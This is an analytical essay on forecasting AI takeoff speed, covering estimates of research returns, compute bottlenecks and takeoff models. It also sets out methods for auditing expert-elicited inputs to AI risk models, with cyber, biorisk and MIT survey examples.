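METR's own uncertainty covers several of these positions. It would not be surprised if Anthropic's total speedup were anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, which turns a total speedup of 2x into 1.7x from AI, the speedup from AI alone lies between about 1.2x and 2.4x. Repeating the filter across that range would show how much the 2027 forecast depends on the 1.7x figure.

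## Measuring the parameters that decide takeoff speed

A forecast of when AI will automate AI research leaves open how fast AI will improve afterwards. In most takeoff models, that speed depends mainly on the returns to research, r, which must exceed one for progress to accelerate. Researchers have estimated r from several kinds of data and still disagree about whether it exceeds one. They disagree even more about whether AI labour can make up for a shortage of computing power.

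### Where the threshold comes from

The usual growth equation is the one in the AI Futures Model with one more exponent:

dS/dt = a × E^λ × S^(1 − β).

E is research effort and a is a constant. As before, S is software efficiency and β represents the growing difficulty of improving it. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers working in parallel usually make less than twice the progress.

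Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort E grows in proportion to software efficiency S, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing E with S makes the growth rate of software proportional to S^(λ − β), so each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Doublings get faster only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above one. The table sets β to 1 and assumes the first doubling takes a month.

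| λ | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.87 | 6 months |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 months |

With r at 1.2, the equation gives infinite software improvement after about eight months, so any realistic model needs a ceiling. But even with r at 0.8, ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, take less than two years. Over a period that short, the initial pace of improvement can matter more than whether r is above or below 1.

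The value of r doesn't determine how strong the acceleration is, either. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last instead of 0.87.

### Estimates on both sides of one

Nobody can observe λ and β directly. But if software improvement and research inputs have both grown at steady rates, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty. In that case r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of inputs.

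The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers test how much each update improves its play and record how many tests they run. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts the improvements into equivalent computing time, uses the number of tests as the research input, and gets an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which puts the estimate only slightly more than one standard error from the threshold.

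Epoch had only one average growth rate for each of computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and solvers for logic problems. In each case, it started from a broad range of possible values and updated on that one data point. All four medians were above one, but none significantly. The vision data also measure training efficiency, while the threshold depends on how efficiently automated researchers run once trained.

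In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) added language models, using published papers as the input. They point out that counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. Counting more academic research would probably raise the estimate of r, because academic inputs have grown more slowly than those of AI companies.

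Another estimate of r uses company data. Since late 2022, OpenAI's compute spending has grown at about 1.3 a year in natural logarithms and its staff at 0.85. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight and staff the rest, combined inputs grew at 1.15. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, so r, the ratio of efficiency growth to input growth, is about 0.96.

| Data | Central estimate of r | Range |
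|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, papers as input | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, papers as input | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| OpenAI's compute and staff | 0.96 | not given |
| Tadepalli's efficiency ratio | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The ranges for papers and Stockfish come from Tadepalli's table. Epoch estimates a value of about 0.25 for the whole US economy, so software research seems to have unusually high returns.

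Tadepalli's ratio depends heavily on how one measures efficiency. It is efficiency growth of 0.92 divided by staff growth of 0.86, and the 0.92 is a weighted average of four sources. Three of the sources would individually give an r of 1.36, 1.15 and 1.07, while the fourth would give 0.10. The fourth is a study in which researchers retrained old AI designs with and without particular innovations. They attributed a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency to innovations between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of it was independent of scale. The rest depended on growth in computing power, and takeoff models hold computing power fixed.

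Tadepalli's simulation draws efficiency growth mostly from between 0.42 and 2.02, so it almost never samples values near the lowest source's estimate of 0.09. If the simulation instead drew from each source's own range in proportion to its weight, r would exceed one in about 57% of draws by a rough calculation, compared with 56% in Tadepalli's version. The share barely changes because the low outlier no longer pulls down draws from the other three sources. The remaining 43% differ from their counterparts in Tadepalli's version, however, because in more than a third of them software progress nearly stops without new hardware.

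### Two answers from the same 27 observations

Most of these estimates do not account for the compute available for experiments, which stays the same after automation while AI labour multiplies. If labour has a third of the weight in research, effort rises only as the cube root of labour, so Ho and Whitfill divide their estimates by three. Every central estimate then falls below one, and only the top of the range for language models stays above one, at 1.07.

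Dividing by three is a middle case. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Here it is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above one, labour can replace missing compute, and an r above one is enough for an explosion. If σ is exactly one, r must still exceed one after a reduction like Ho and Whitfill's. If σ is below one, a shortage of compute eventually stops the acceleration unless ideas get easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers alone could set off an explosion.

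Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, but the years they list for each company add up to 25, and they don't explain the other two. Their baseline model uses labour and raw compute as inputs. The alternative replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Standard errors are in brackets.

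| Observations used | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the main estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The two versions differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but the largest models grew so fast that the price of one frontier-size experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share on compute for experiments. They would do that if cheaper compute could replace labour, but also if they couldn't do without experiments that were getting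 more expensive.

Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but the last row is an exception. Its elasticity of 0.89 is below one, which by their own condition reverses the baseline conclusion, although the standard error is too large to rule out a value of one. The estimate from 2020 onwards is also statistically consistent with one.

They acknowledge a deeper problem with the data. They had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company and in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-size experiments and puts training compute on both sides of the regression. The close fit of the alternative version, with an R² of 0.98, is therefore weak evidence for it.

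If σ is below one, its value matters a great deal, because unlimited labour can then multiply research effort by at most 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) when labour and compute have equal weight.

| σ | Largest possible increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2x |
| 0.61 | 3x |
| 0.83 | 32x |
| 0.89 | about 300x |
| 1 or more | no limit |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson uses a value equivalent to 0.83 and gets a limit of about 30x. If the limit were 300x, AI could improve enormously before compute became the obstacle, while at 3x there would hardly be a takeoff.

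One reader objected that the ratio of labour to compute has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this convincing for raw compute but less so for frontier-size experiments. The disagreement is therefore about how well results from small experiments carry over to large models, which can't be inferred from company spending.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

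Davidson's 2023 model covers the whole period of automation instead of starting at its end. One of its two central inputs is the amount of computation needed to train an AI that can do every cognitive task, which Davidson put at 10^36 operations using 2020 algorithms. The other is how much less computation is needed to train an AI that can do 20% of those tasks, weighted by economic value. Davidson guessed 10,000 times less. In the model, as AI takes over tasks, investment rises and research on chips and algorithms speeds up.

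With Davidson's best guesses, AI could do 20% of cognitive work by about 2036 and all of it by 2040. His own probabilities for the length of this takeoff, from 20% to all cognitive work, were 25% for less than a year, 50% for less than three years, and 80% for less than ten. He warned that these probabilities weren't robust, and two checks he published support the warning. Lowering the training requirement to 10^31 operations raised the chance of a takeoff in under a year from 25% to 40%. Measuring takeoff by the automation of AI research, instead of the whole economy, lowered the chance of a takeoff in under three years from 50% to 30%.

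A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum then read the code and found an odd result. If a user makes full automation a thousand times harder than Davidson thought but leaves the difficulty of 20% automation unchanged, the model predicts that AI will reach 6% automation about two and a half years earlier. That milestone matters because the model assumes that investors recognize AI's potential at that point.

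The cause is a structural assumption about how difficulty is spread across tasks. If G is the ratio between the requirements for 100% and 20% automation, the code sets

requirement for 5% = requirement for 20% ÷ G^(5/14).

When G is 10,000, automating 5% of tasks takes 1/27 as much computation as automating 20%. When G is 10 million, it takes 1/316 as much. Raising G to make the hardest tasks harder to automate therefore also makes the easiest ones easier, although nothing about those tasks has changed. The critic rewrote the code so that requirements below 20% no longer depended on G. After that change, raising G no longer moved the early milestones, and takeoff in the harder scenario lasted 11 years instead of 8.6.

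Davidson, commenting on a draft of the critique, reasonably argued that if the tasks above 20% are closely bunched in difficulty, the ones below probably are too, so evidence about one group should shift beliefs about the other. The critic accepted this as a drawback of the rewritten version. But users should be able to accept or reject this argument about the world, and it was hard-coded in the original model.

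The critic also challenged one of Davidson's main conclusions, that for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff finishes earlier. Davidson reached this conclusion through one-at-a-time analysis, changing only G. But whatever makes later tasks hard to automate might also make it harder for AI to substitute for people in research. When the critic changed both inputs and removed another assumption about computing costs, slower takeoffs finished later.

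Replying to another reader, Davidson agreed that the model leaves out the cost of data and moves displaced workers to new tasks instantly. He still thought growth models were the best way to forecast research when its inputs rise much faster than before. Newer data on compute and algorithms later brought the model's date forward from 2040, as the last section noted. Measurement could correct the model's estimates of those two trends, but not yet its estimate of the training requirement, which is still a guess.

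### How much progress fits into a year

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start where full automation of AI research has just arrived. In their scenario, a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. The stock of compute stays fixed, and three inputs determine what follows:

- software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8
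- r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2
- software can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches a limit, and r falls steadily to zero on the way

Their main estimates are a 60% chance that the explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten years into less than one. They also give about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump. This last figure follows from the range they chose for r, because they spread probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, and 58% of the range from 0.4 to 3.6 lies above one on that scale. Lowering the bottom of the range to 0.3 would reduce the share to 52%.

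A short calculation reproduces the one-year odds without r or the limit. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of recent progress, so fitting three years of total progress into one requires software to advance six times as fast as before. On their scale, 60% of the range from 2 to 32 lies above 6. Fitting ten years of progress into one requires software to advance 20 times as fast, and 17% of the range lies above 20.

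| Progress | Time taken | Davidson and Houlden | Initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year or less | about 60% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year or less | about 20% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months or less | about 40% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months or less | about 10% | 0% |

The feedback loop clearly changes only the four-month odds. Over a full year, runs that accelerate and runs that slow down probably offset each other. Even the median run, with r starting at 1.2 and a limit about ten orders of magnitude away, stops accelerating after five or six doublings, when software is about 40 times better and r falls below one. The one-year forecast therefore depends mostly on the initial speed-up, which comes from surveys of AI researchers, lists of things automated researchers could do, and a simple growth model.

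That growth model fixes σ at one, an assumption Davidson and Houlden describe as important. Neither of Whitfill and Wu's main estimates is close to one. A σ well below one would limit both the initial speed-up and the feedback that follows.

A reader of the paper argued that its formality would mislead people. The reader thought that 40 pages, a simulation and several named economic models were out of proportion to the evidence, and that most people would assume a forecast of the explosion's size contained evidence about the limit that determines it. Davidson replied that the paper did contain some evidence about the limit. For example, it estimates how far automated researchers would be from the efficiency of human learning and lists ways that software might exceed it. But he agreed that some of the numbers were experts' guesses, and that lay readers easily overestimate how much evidence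 supports such work. He removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of how big the explosion would be and added warnings about guesswork.

The objection is strongest against the ten-year figure, because ten years of progress requires ten orders of magnitude, which is in the middle of the guessed range for the limit. Three years of progress requires only three orders of magnitude, half of the lowest limit considered. Davidson's defence of the simulation is also fair, since readers who disagree with an input can change it and see the result. The shortcut above was possible only because he and Houlden published their ranges.

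### A reviewer outside the model's range

In GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, AI automation earns money that companies invest in more chips. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reviewed the model in *Comments from Ryan*, which Epoch published. He praised its treatment of investment in chip factories but thought it made "fatal assumptions" about takeoff, in effect ignoring AI that is faster or better than people at research.

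For an audit, Greenblatt's most useful comment is that GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median. When an informed reviewer's central expectation lies outside nearly all of a model's runs, the runs don't cover the disagreement that matters. Greenblatt suspected that no setting of the inputs would reproduce his view, which would mean the gap comes from the model's structure. He wasn't sure, because he had spent only about three hours on the review and had trouble with the website. According to the AI Futures Project, Epoch doesn't claim that GATE is a good model of the period after AI research is automated, and Davidson doesn't claim it for his 2023 model either.

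### Takeoff through better judgement

The AI Futures Model measures the feedback differently. It treats research taste as the likely main source of a software explosion, because better taste gets more out of the same compute, and tests whether improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of research speed quicker than the last. That depends on how much more valuable the best researchers' experiments are than the median researcher's, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

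In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, so taste alone doesn't produce an explosion. Doublings get faster in 38% of simulated runs. In 17%, they speed up at least as sharply as in the older *AI 2027* takeoff model, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the last. At the new median rate, ten doublings take 26 times as long as the first, compared with about three times as long at the old rate.

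The new model also gives a 38% chance that the whole takeoff, from superhuman coder to superintelligence, is at least as fast as the old model's median. This result differs from the previous one, despite the identical number, because it includes growth in compute and further automation of coding. Takeoff can therefore be fast even when taste alone would not sustain it.

These probabilities depend on when automation arrives. Among runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have feedback stronger than the old model's median, about twice the share in all runs. The 38% from all runs is therefore too low for anyone who adopts the group's November forecast of 2027. But the link between early automation and strong feedback comes partly from the forecasters' assumption that AI that improves quickly at coding also improves quickly at taste. Kokotajlo, who helped build the model, wasn't sure that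 an early start should go with a fast takeoff, because companies will have accumulated far more compute if automation comes late.

Lifland adjusted the model's results using his own judgement. He raised the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. He made the larger change mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy.

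### What AI companies observe

AI companies could in principle see the feedback loop starting. At Google, AI's share of new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Engineers and AI agents also finished one complex code migration six times as fast as they could have a year earlier.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organizational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building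 its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

The two statements are hard to reconcile without the underlying data. Progress may have changed in the weeks between them, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant something that the index doesn't capture. The October report deserves more weight because it is based on a measured trend, although DeepMind chose the measure.

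A steady index is weak evidence against a later explosion. If coding takes 40% of researchers' time and AI makes all of it six times as fast, researchers get through their work 1.5 times as fast. If labour has a third of the weight in research, software progress speeds up by only 14%, and total progress by about 7% if hardware accounts for half of it. Few indices could detect a change that small. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed would be much harder to explain with such a small effect, which is one reason the dispute over the cause of the doubling matters.

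Ho and Whitfill propose measuring σ directly by randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also want to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. One reader doubted that such experiments would add much to existing research and preferred to study the obstacles to automating real research tasks, such as learning from little data. Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the question either. Testing at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a frontier model, so only a few companies could do it.

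## Auditing inputs that come from expert judgement

Experiments could settle some disputes about takeoff, but no experiment can measure how often AI causes a catastrophe, and there are no past cases to count. Modellers have to start from something they can observe, such as a benchmark score or a smaller incident, and ask experts what it implies about the risk of catastrophe.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are no data linking benchmark scores to changes in real attacks. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims often conceal their losses. A controlled trial could measure the link for some kinds of attack, but hardly for state espionage, and it could only test AI that already exists.

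A simulation samples from an expert's range in the same way whether the expert spent a month or ten seconds on the estimate, so an auditor needs a separate measure of how credible the estimate is.

### Scoring where a number came from

Funtowicz and Ravetz's NUSAP notation describes a number in five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. For an estimate of the average temperature of the northern hemisphere in 1300, the numeral might be 14.1 and the unit °C. The spread is the statistical error, and the assessment is a short verdict on reliability, such as "conservative". The pedigree scores the way the number was produced. Saltelli and colleagues list four criteria for it, each on a five-point scale, numbered here from 0 to 4.

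| Criterion | What it asks | Score of 4 | Score of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | How close is the thing measured to the thing of interest? | The same thing | No clear connection |
| Empirical basis | What data lie behind the number? | Large sample of direct measurements | Crude speculation |
| Rigour | How good was the method? | Best available practice | No discernible rigour |
| Validation | Has anyone checked the result? | Comparison with independent measurements | No check |

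Tree rings are a fair proxy for temperature but not a direct measure of it, so an estimate based on them scores lower on the first criterion, however carefully the researchers measured the rings.

The auditor then plots each input by its pedigree and its influence on the result. The auditor can estimate influence with a sensitivity analysis or, for assumptions that can't be quantified, by asking experts to rank them. Inputs that are both influential and poorly founded should be examined first, while poorly founded inputs that barely affect the result can wait. Lo Piano and colleagues think the scores themselves matter less than the discussion that goes into agreeing on them.

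### The assumptions behind half a case a year

The Dutch estimate of childhood leukaemia from power lines is a good test of the method. The public health institute, RIVM, first estimated 0.2 to 1 extra cases a year, out of about 110, in *Magnetische velden van hoogspanningslijnen en leukemie bij kinderen*. A 2003 recalculation used the same steps with better data on the lines and the children living near them, and the institute's estimate narrowed to 0.4 to 0.5. The evidence that power lines cause leukaemia had not improved.

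The calculation was simple. RIVM estimated how far magnetic fields of various strengths extend from each line, counted the homes inside each zone, converted homes into residents and residents into children, and applied the increase in risk found in earlier studies. Reviewers later listed 35 assumptions, 28 of which came before the first of these steps.

De Jong, Wardekker and van der Sluijs published the review as *Onzekerheden en aannames in kwantitatieve analyse gezondheidsrisico van hoogspanningslijnen* (2010). They held a workshop where six people ranked the assumptions by influence and scored the most influential ones on six criteria designed for assumptions rather than measurements. The criteria included plausibility, the number of alternatives, agreement among experts, and how far the choice might reflect the analyst's own interests. The pedigree in the table is the median score over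 the six criteria. Influence is also out of 4, with the original scale reversed so that 4 is the strongest.

| Assumption, in order of ranking | Pedigree | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Fields from power lines cause childhood leukaemia | 1.5 | 4 |
| Power lines are the main source of differences in children's exposure | 3 | 3.5 |
| The long-term average field is what does the harm | 0.5 | 4 |
| There is a threshold below which fields are harmless | 0.5 | 4 |
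| The current in the year before diagnosis is typical | 3 | 0.5 |
| Field strength and time at home determine the dose | 1 | 4 |
| The width of each zone is correct | 1.5 | 4 |
| No other factor explains the link | 1.5 | 3 |

Saltelli and colleagues summarize that the most influential assumptions also had the lowest pedigree. This is broadly right, except that the second-ranked assumption had a pedigree of 3. That score is doubtful because some participants understood the assumption differently from others, and because the score is a median over six criteria, which doesn't show that the assumption got only 0.5 on plausibility. It scored low there because homes contain many other sources of magnetic fields.

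De Jong and colleagues also sort the assumptions inconsistently. They count the last one in the table among the better-founded assumptions, although it scores 1.5, the same as two they class as poorly founded. An auditor who uses pedigree scores should show the score for each criterion and set the cut-off before seeing the results.

The choice of participants could also have been a problem. Three of the six worked for KEMA, the engineering firm that had calculated the fields, and a fourth worked for RIVM, so they were partly marking their own work. They don't seem to have been lenient, since the zone widths that KEMA and RIVM had calculated together scored only 1.5.

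De Jong and colleagues concluded that it was too early for a reliable number. They described the 0.4 to 0.5 cases as the outcome of one scenario, in which all the provisional assumptions are true. Eight years later, the Health Council of the Netherlands, in *Power lines and health part I childhood cancer* (2018), still found no proven causal link and still advised keeping new homes and power lines apart as a precaution.

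### Nine experts and a model of cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues, many of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, built nine models of how AI could increase the harm from cyberattacks. Each model multiplies four factors:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The modellers first estimated each factor for a world in which attackers have no useful AI. They then asked how it would change if attackers had an AI that could solve security benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts for these estimates, and nine agreed to take part. The experts worked on only one of the nine models, which concerns ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For every factor at every level of difficulty, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the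 true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again in private.

To combine the answers, the simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values together, and repeats. This keeps a generally optimistic or pessimistic expert's answers together, which Froolow's shuffling of survey answers did not. But it gives all nine experts equal weight, so a single high answer can dominate the mean. If one expert's estimate of the harm is 20 times each of the other eight, it accounts for 71% of the mean.

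The shape of each expert's range matters as much as the best guess. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues use a distribution with the mean

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6,

where a is the minimum, m the most likely value and b the maximum. If these are 1, 2 and 27, the mean is 6, three times the most likely value. Suppose AI raises the most likely value to 3, but the expert now gives a narrower range, from 1 to 5. The mean falls to 3. The expert thinks AI makes matters worse, yet the model reports that it halves the harm.

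For the eight models without a human panel, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. In two of those models, expected harm fell when attackers gained the best AI of late 2025. The team thinks two things contributed to the fall. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools could get in the way of skilled attackers, and they gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the skewed ones in the baseline.

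Replacing the panel of human experts with simulated experts changed the results in the one model where the two could be compared. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. Once multiplied through the model, these differences could change the estimated increase in harm by more than a factor of ten. The estimates from the other eight models may therefore be systematically too low.

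The human answers also had faults. One expert gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for easy and hard tasks. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, as people who know they are outliers probably should. The correlation between disagreement and range width varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts were probably overconfident.

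The team's sensitivity analysis used Borgonovo's delta, which measures how much the whole distribution of the output changes, on average, once the true value of one input is known. All four factors contributed about equally. Since this result gives an auditor no reason to start with one factor over another, pedigree helps the auditor choose.

### Scoring two inputs

The illustrative scores below are for two inputs to a model like this one. The first is the damage from a successful attack in a world without useful AI. The second is the number of attackers once AI can solve every task in the benchmarks.

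| Criterion | Damage per attack, without AI | Attackers, with AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 3: reported losses, which leave out hidden attacks | 1: tasks measure skill, but not who would want to attack |
| Empirical basis | 2: incomplete and inconsistent records | 1: educated guesses |
| Rigour | 2: modellers' estimate, reviewed by an expert | 3: structured estimates in two rounds |
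| Validation | 2: several sources to compare, which often disagree | 0: nothing to compare with |
| Total out of 16 | 9 | 5 |

The second input scored higher on rigour because a panel of nine is more careful than a single reviewer. Its total is low because of the material the panel had to work with. An auditor would have to raise all four of its scores by one point to match the first input's total.

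The auditor next compares how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in the result. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, and if the errors are independent, the variances of those logarithms add too. Suppose the damage is uncertain by a factor of 2 in either direction and the number of attackers by a factor of 5, taking each as one standard deviation. The variances are (ln 2)² = 0.48 and (ln 5)² = 2.59, so the number of attackers accounts for 84% of their combined variance. The auditor should examine that input first, because it is both more influential and less well founded.

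Suppose instead that the experts were overconfident and put the number of attackers within a factor of 1.2. The variance would drop to 0.03, and the same input would account for only 6% of the uncertainty. A sensitivity analysis would rank it as unimportant because the experts had understated their ignorance. The pedigree score would still be 5 out of 16. A low pedigree score with a narrow range is therefore a warning sign for an elicited input, and the auditor should widen the range before trusting the ranking.

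### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

Biological misuse is harder to estimate than cybercrime because there are far fewer incidents to learn from. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% assuming AI gains several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

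Most participants expected AI to beat human experts on that test only after 2030, but it had already done so. This makes the 0.3% a poor estimate of current risk, because they gave it while picturing weaker AI than already existed. The mistake doesn't invalidate the 1.5%, which is conditional on AI having those capabilities.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simple model, based on historical cases and expert estimates, for the narrower event of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. In this model, the yearly probability rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI gives substantially more science graduates the necessary skills, which the report equates with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing the deaths by the increase in probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. This input affects the result as much as the probability does and deserves its own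 pedigree score.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests) reviewed that model and gave similar medians, though with high uncertainty. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because reviewers who start from a finished model tend to stay close to its numbers. Murray and colleagues suspect the same bias in their own reviews.

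The choice of expert panel can matter more than anything in the model. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a large forecasting tournament in 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen at 0.8%, and the median biorisk expert put it at 3%. For human extinction from the same cause, the medians were 0.01% and 1%. The gap between the panels grew from a factor of about four to 100 as the outcome became more extreme.

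### What MIT's 10% depends on

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the largest recent elicitation, which covers AI risk as a whole. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts for an MIT project between September and November 2025, using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. The main estimate is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if nobody takes further measures against them.

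MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the public, states that those 18 risks "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes". A footnote in the full study qualifies this, stating that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies" and that 10% is only a reference level for comparing risks.

The word "catastrophic" covers more than most readers will imagine. A risk qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy. The bioterrorism report treats 12,000 deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion. Under that conversion, the financial threshold is about 80 times lower than the one for deaths. Crime could reach the financial threshold without anything resembling a disaster. If cybercrime costs $300 billion a year,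 AI would need to raise that annual cost by only about 7% for five years.

Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. The change was sensible, but it shows how much the headline result depends on the scale. It also left a gap between the top two levels. The level below catastrophic stops at $10 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no correct answer to choose.

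Recruitment may also have raised the figures, because people worried about AI are probably more likely to volunteer. Of 826 experts whom the team invited directly or through colleagues, 163 took part, and the rest of the panel came through a public sign-up form or targeted outreach. Each expert rated only the risks in their own field, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. The team also asked all the experts to choose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, which gave a different order. Overreliance on AI came eighth by that measure and 20th by severity.

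Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. They describe their results as broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a loose standard for a claim about a 10% threshold. The highest of the 24 figures is 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities. If the panel's estimates were ten times too high, that figure would fall to about 2%, and none of the risks would reach 10%.

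Averaging also affects the count, because each figure is the mean of the experts' probabilities and the experts disagreed most about the catastrophic end of the scale. Suppose 80 people out of 100 give a risk 5% and the other 20 give it 60%. The mean is 16% and the median is 5%, so the risk passes the threshold although four-fifths of the panel put it well below. "Experts judged" therefore suggests more agreement than a mean above the threshold requires, though the mean itself isn't wrong. The data are public, so an auditor can recount the 18 using medians, or after dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers.

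Even with the mean, some risks are too close to call. The figure for false information is 12.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9–18.1%. This interval accounts only for the variation from recruiting different people from the same pool, not for the possibility that the whole pool is mistaken.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint probability and warn against inferring one from the individual figures. A joint probability would depend on how much the risks overlap. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. If the risks coincided completely, the chance would be no more than the highest single figure, 21.5%. The categories do overlap, since an AI-designed weapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and the same events could cause several of the outcomes.

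The team also asked the experts about a future with "pragmatic" measures against AI risks, and the estimates for five risks stayed above 10%. The team deliberately kept the description short, so each expert had to imagine what governments and companies would do. The fall from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities therefore does not estimate the effect of any particular policy.

### Estimates under the EU's Code of Practice

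AI companies face the same difficulties when they estimate the risks of their own models. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It covers four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, quotes the Code's definition of risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a model could lead to such a risk. Developers who sign the Code also agree to estimate the probability and severity of the harm, either as numbers or as a qualitative rating.

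A rating such as "moderate" has no number, unit or uncertainty range. An auditor could first ask what range of probabilities and harms the word covers, and over what period. Without that definition, a company could keep the same rating while the risk grew tenfold.

The auditor would next ask for the exact questions, the number of people who answered and how many of them work for the company. The company should also provide the individual answers, without names, so the auditor can compare the mean with the median and recalculate the result with each expert left out in turn. For the most influential inputs, the company could publish a pedigree score and say what evidence would change the estimate. It can do all of this without revealing how an attack would work.

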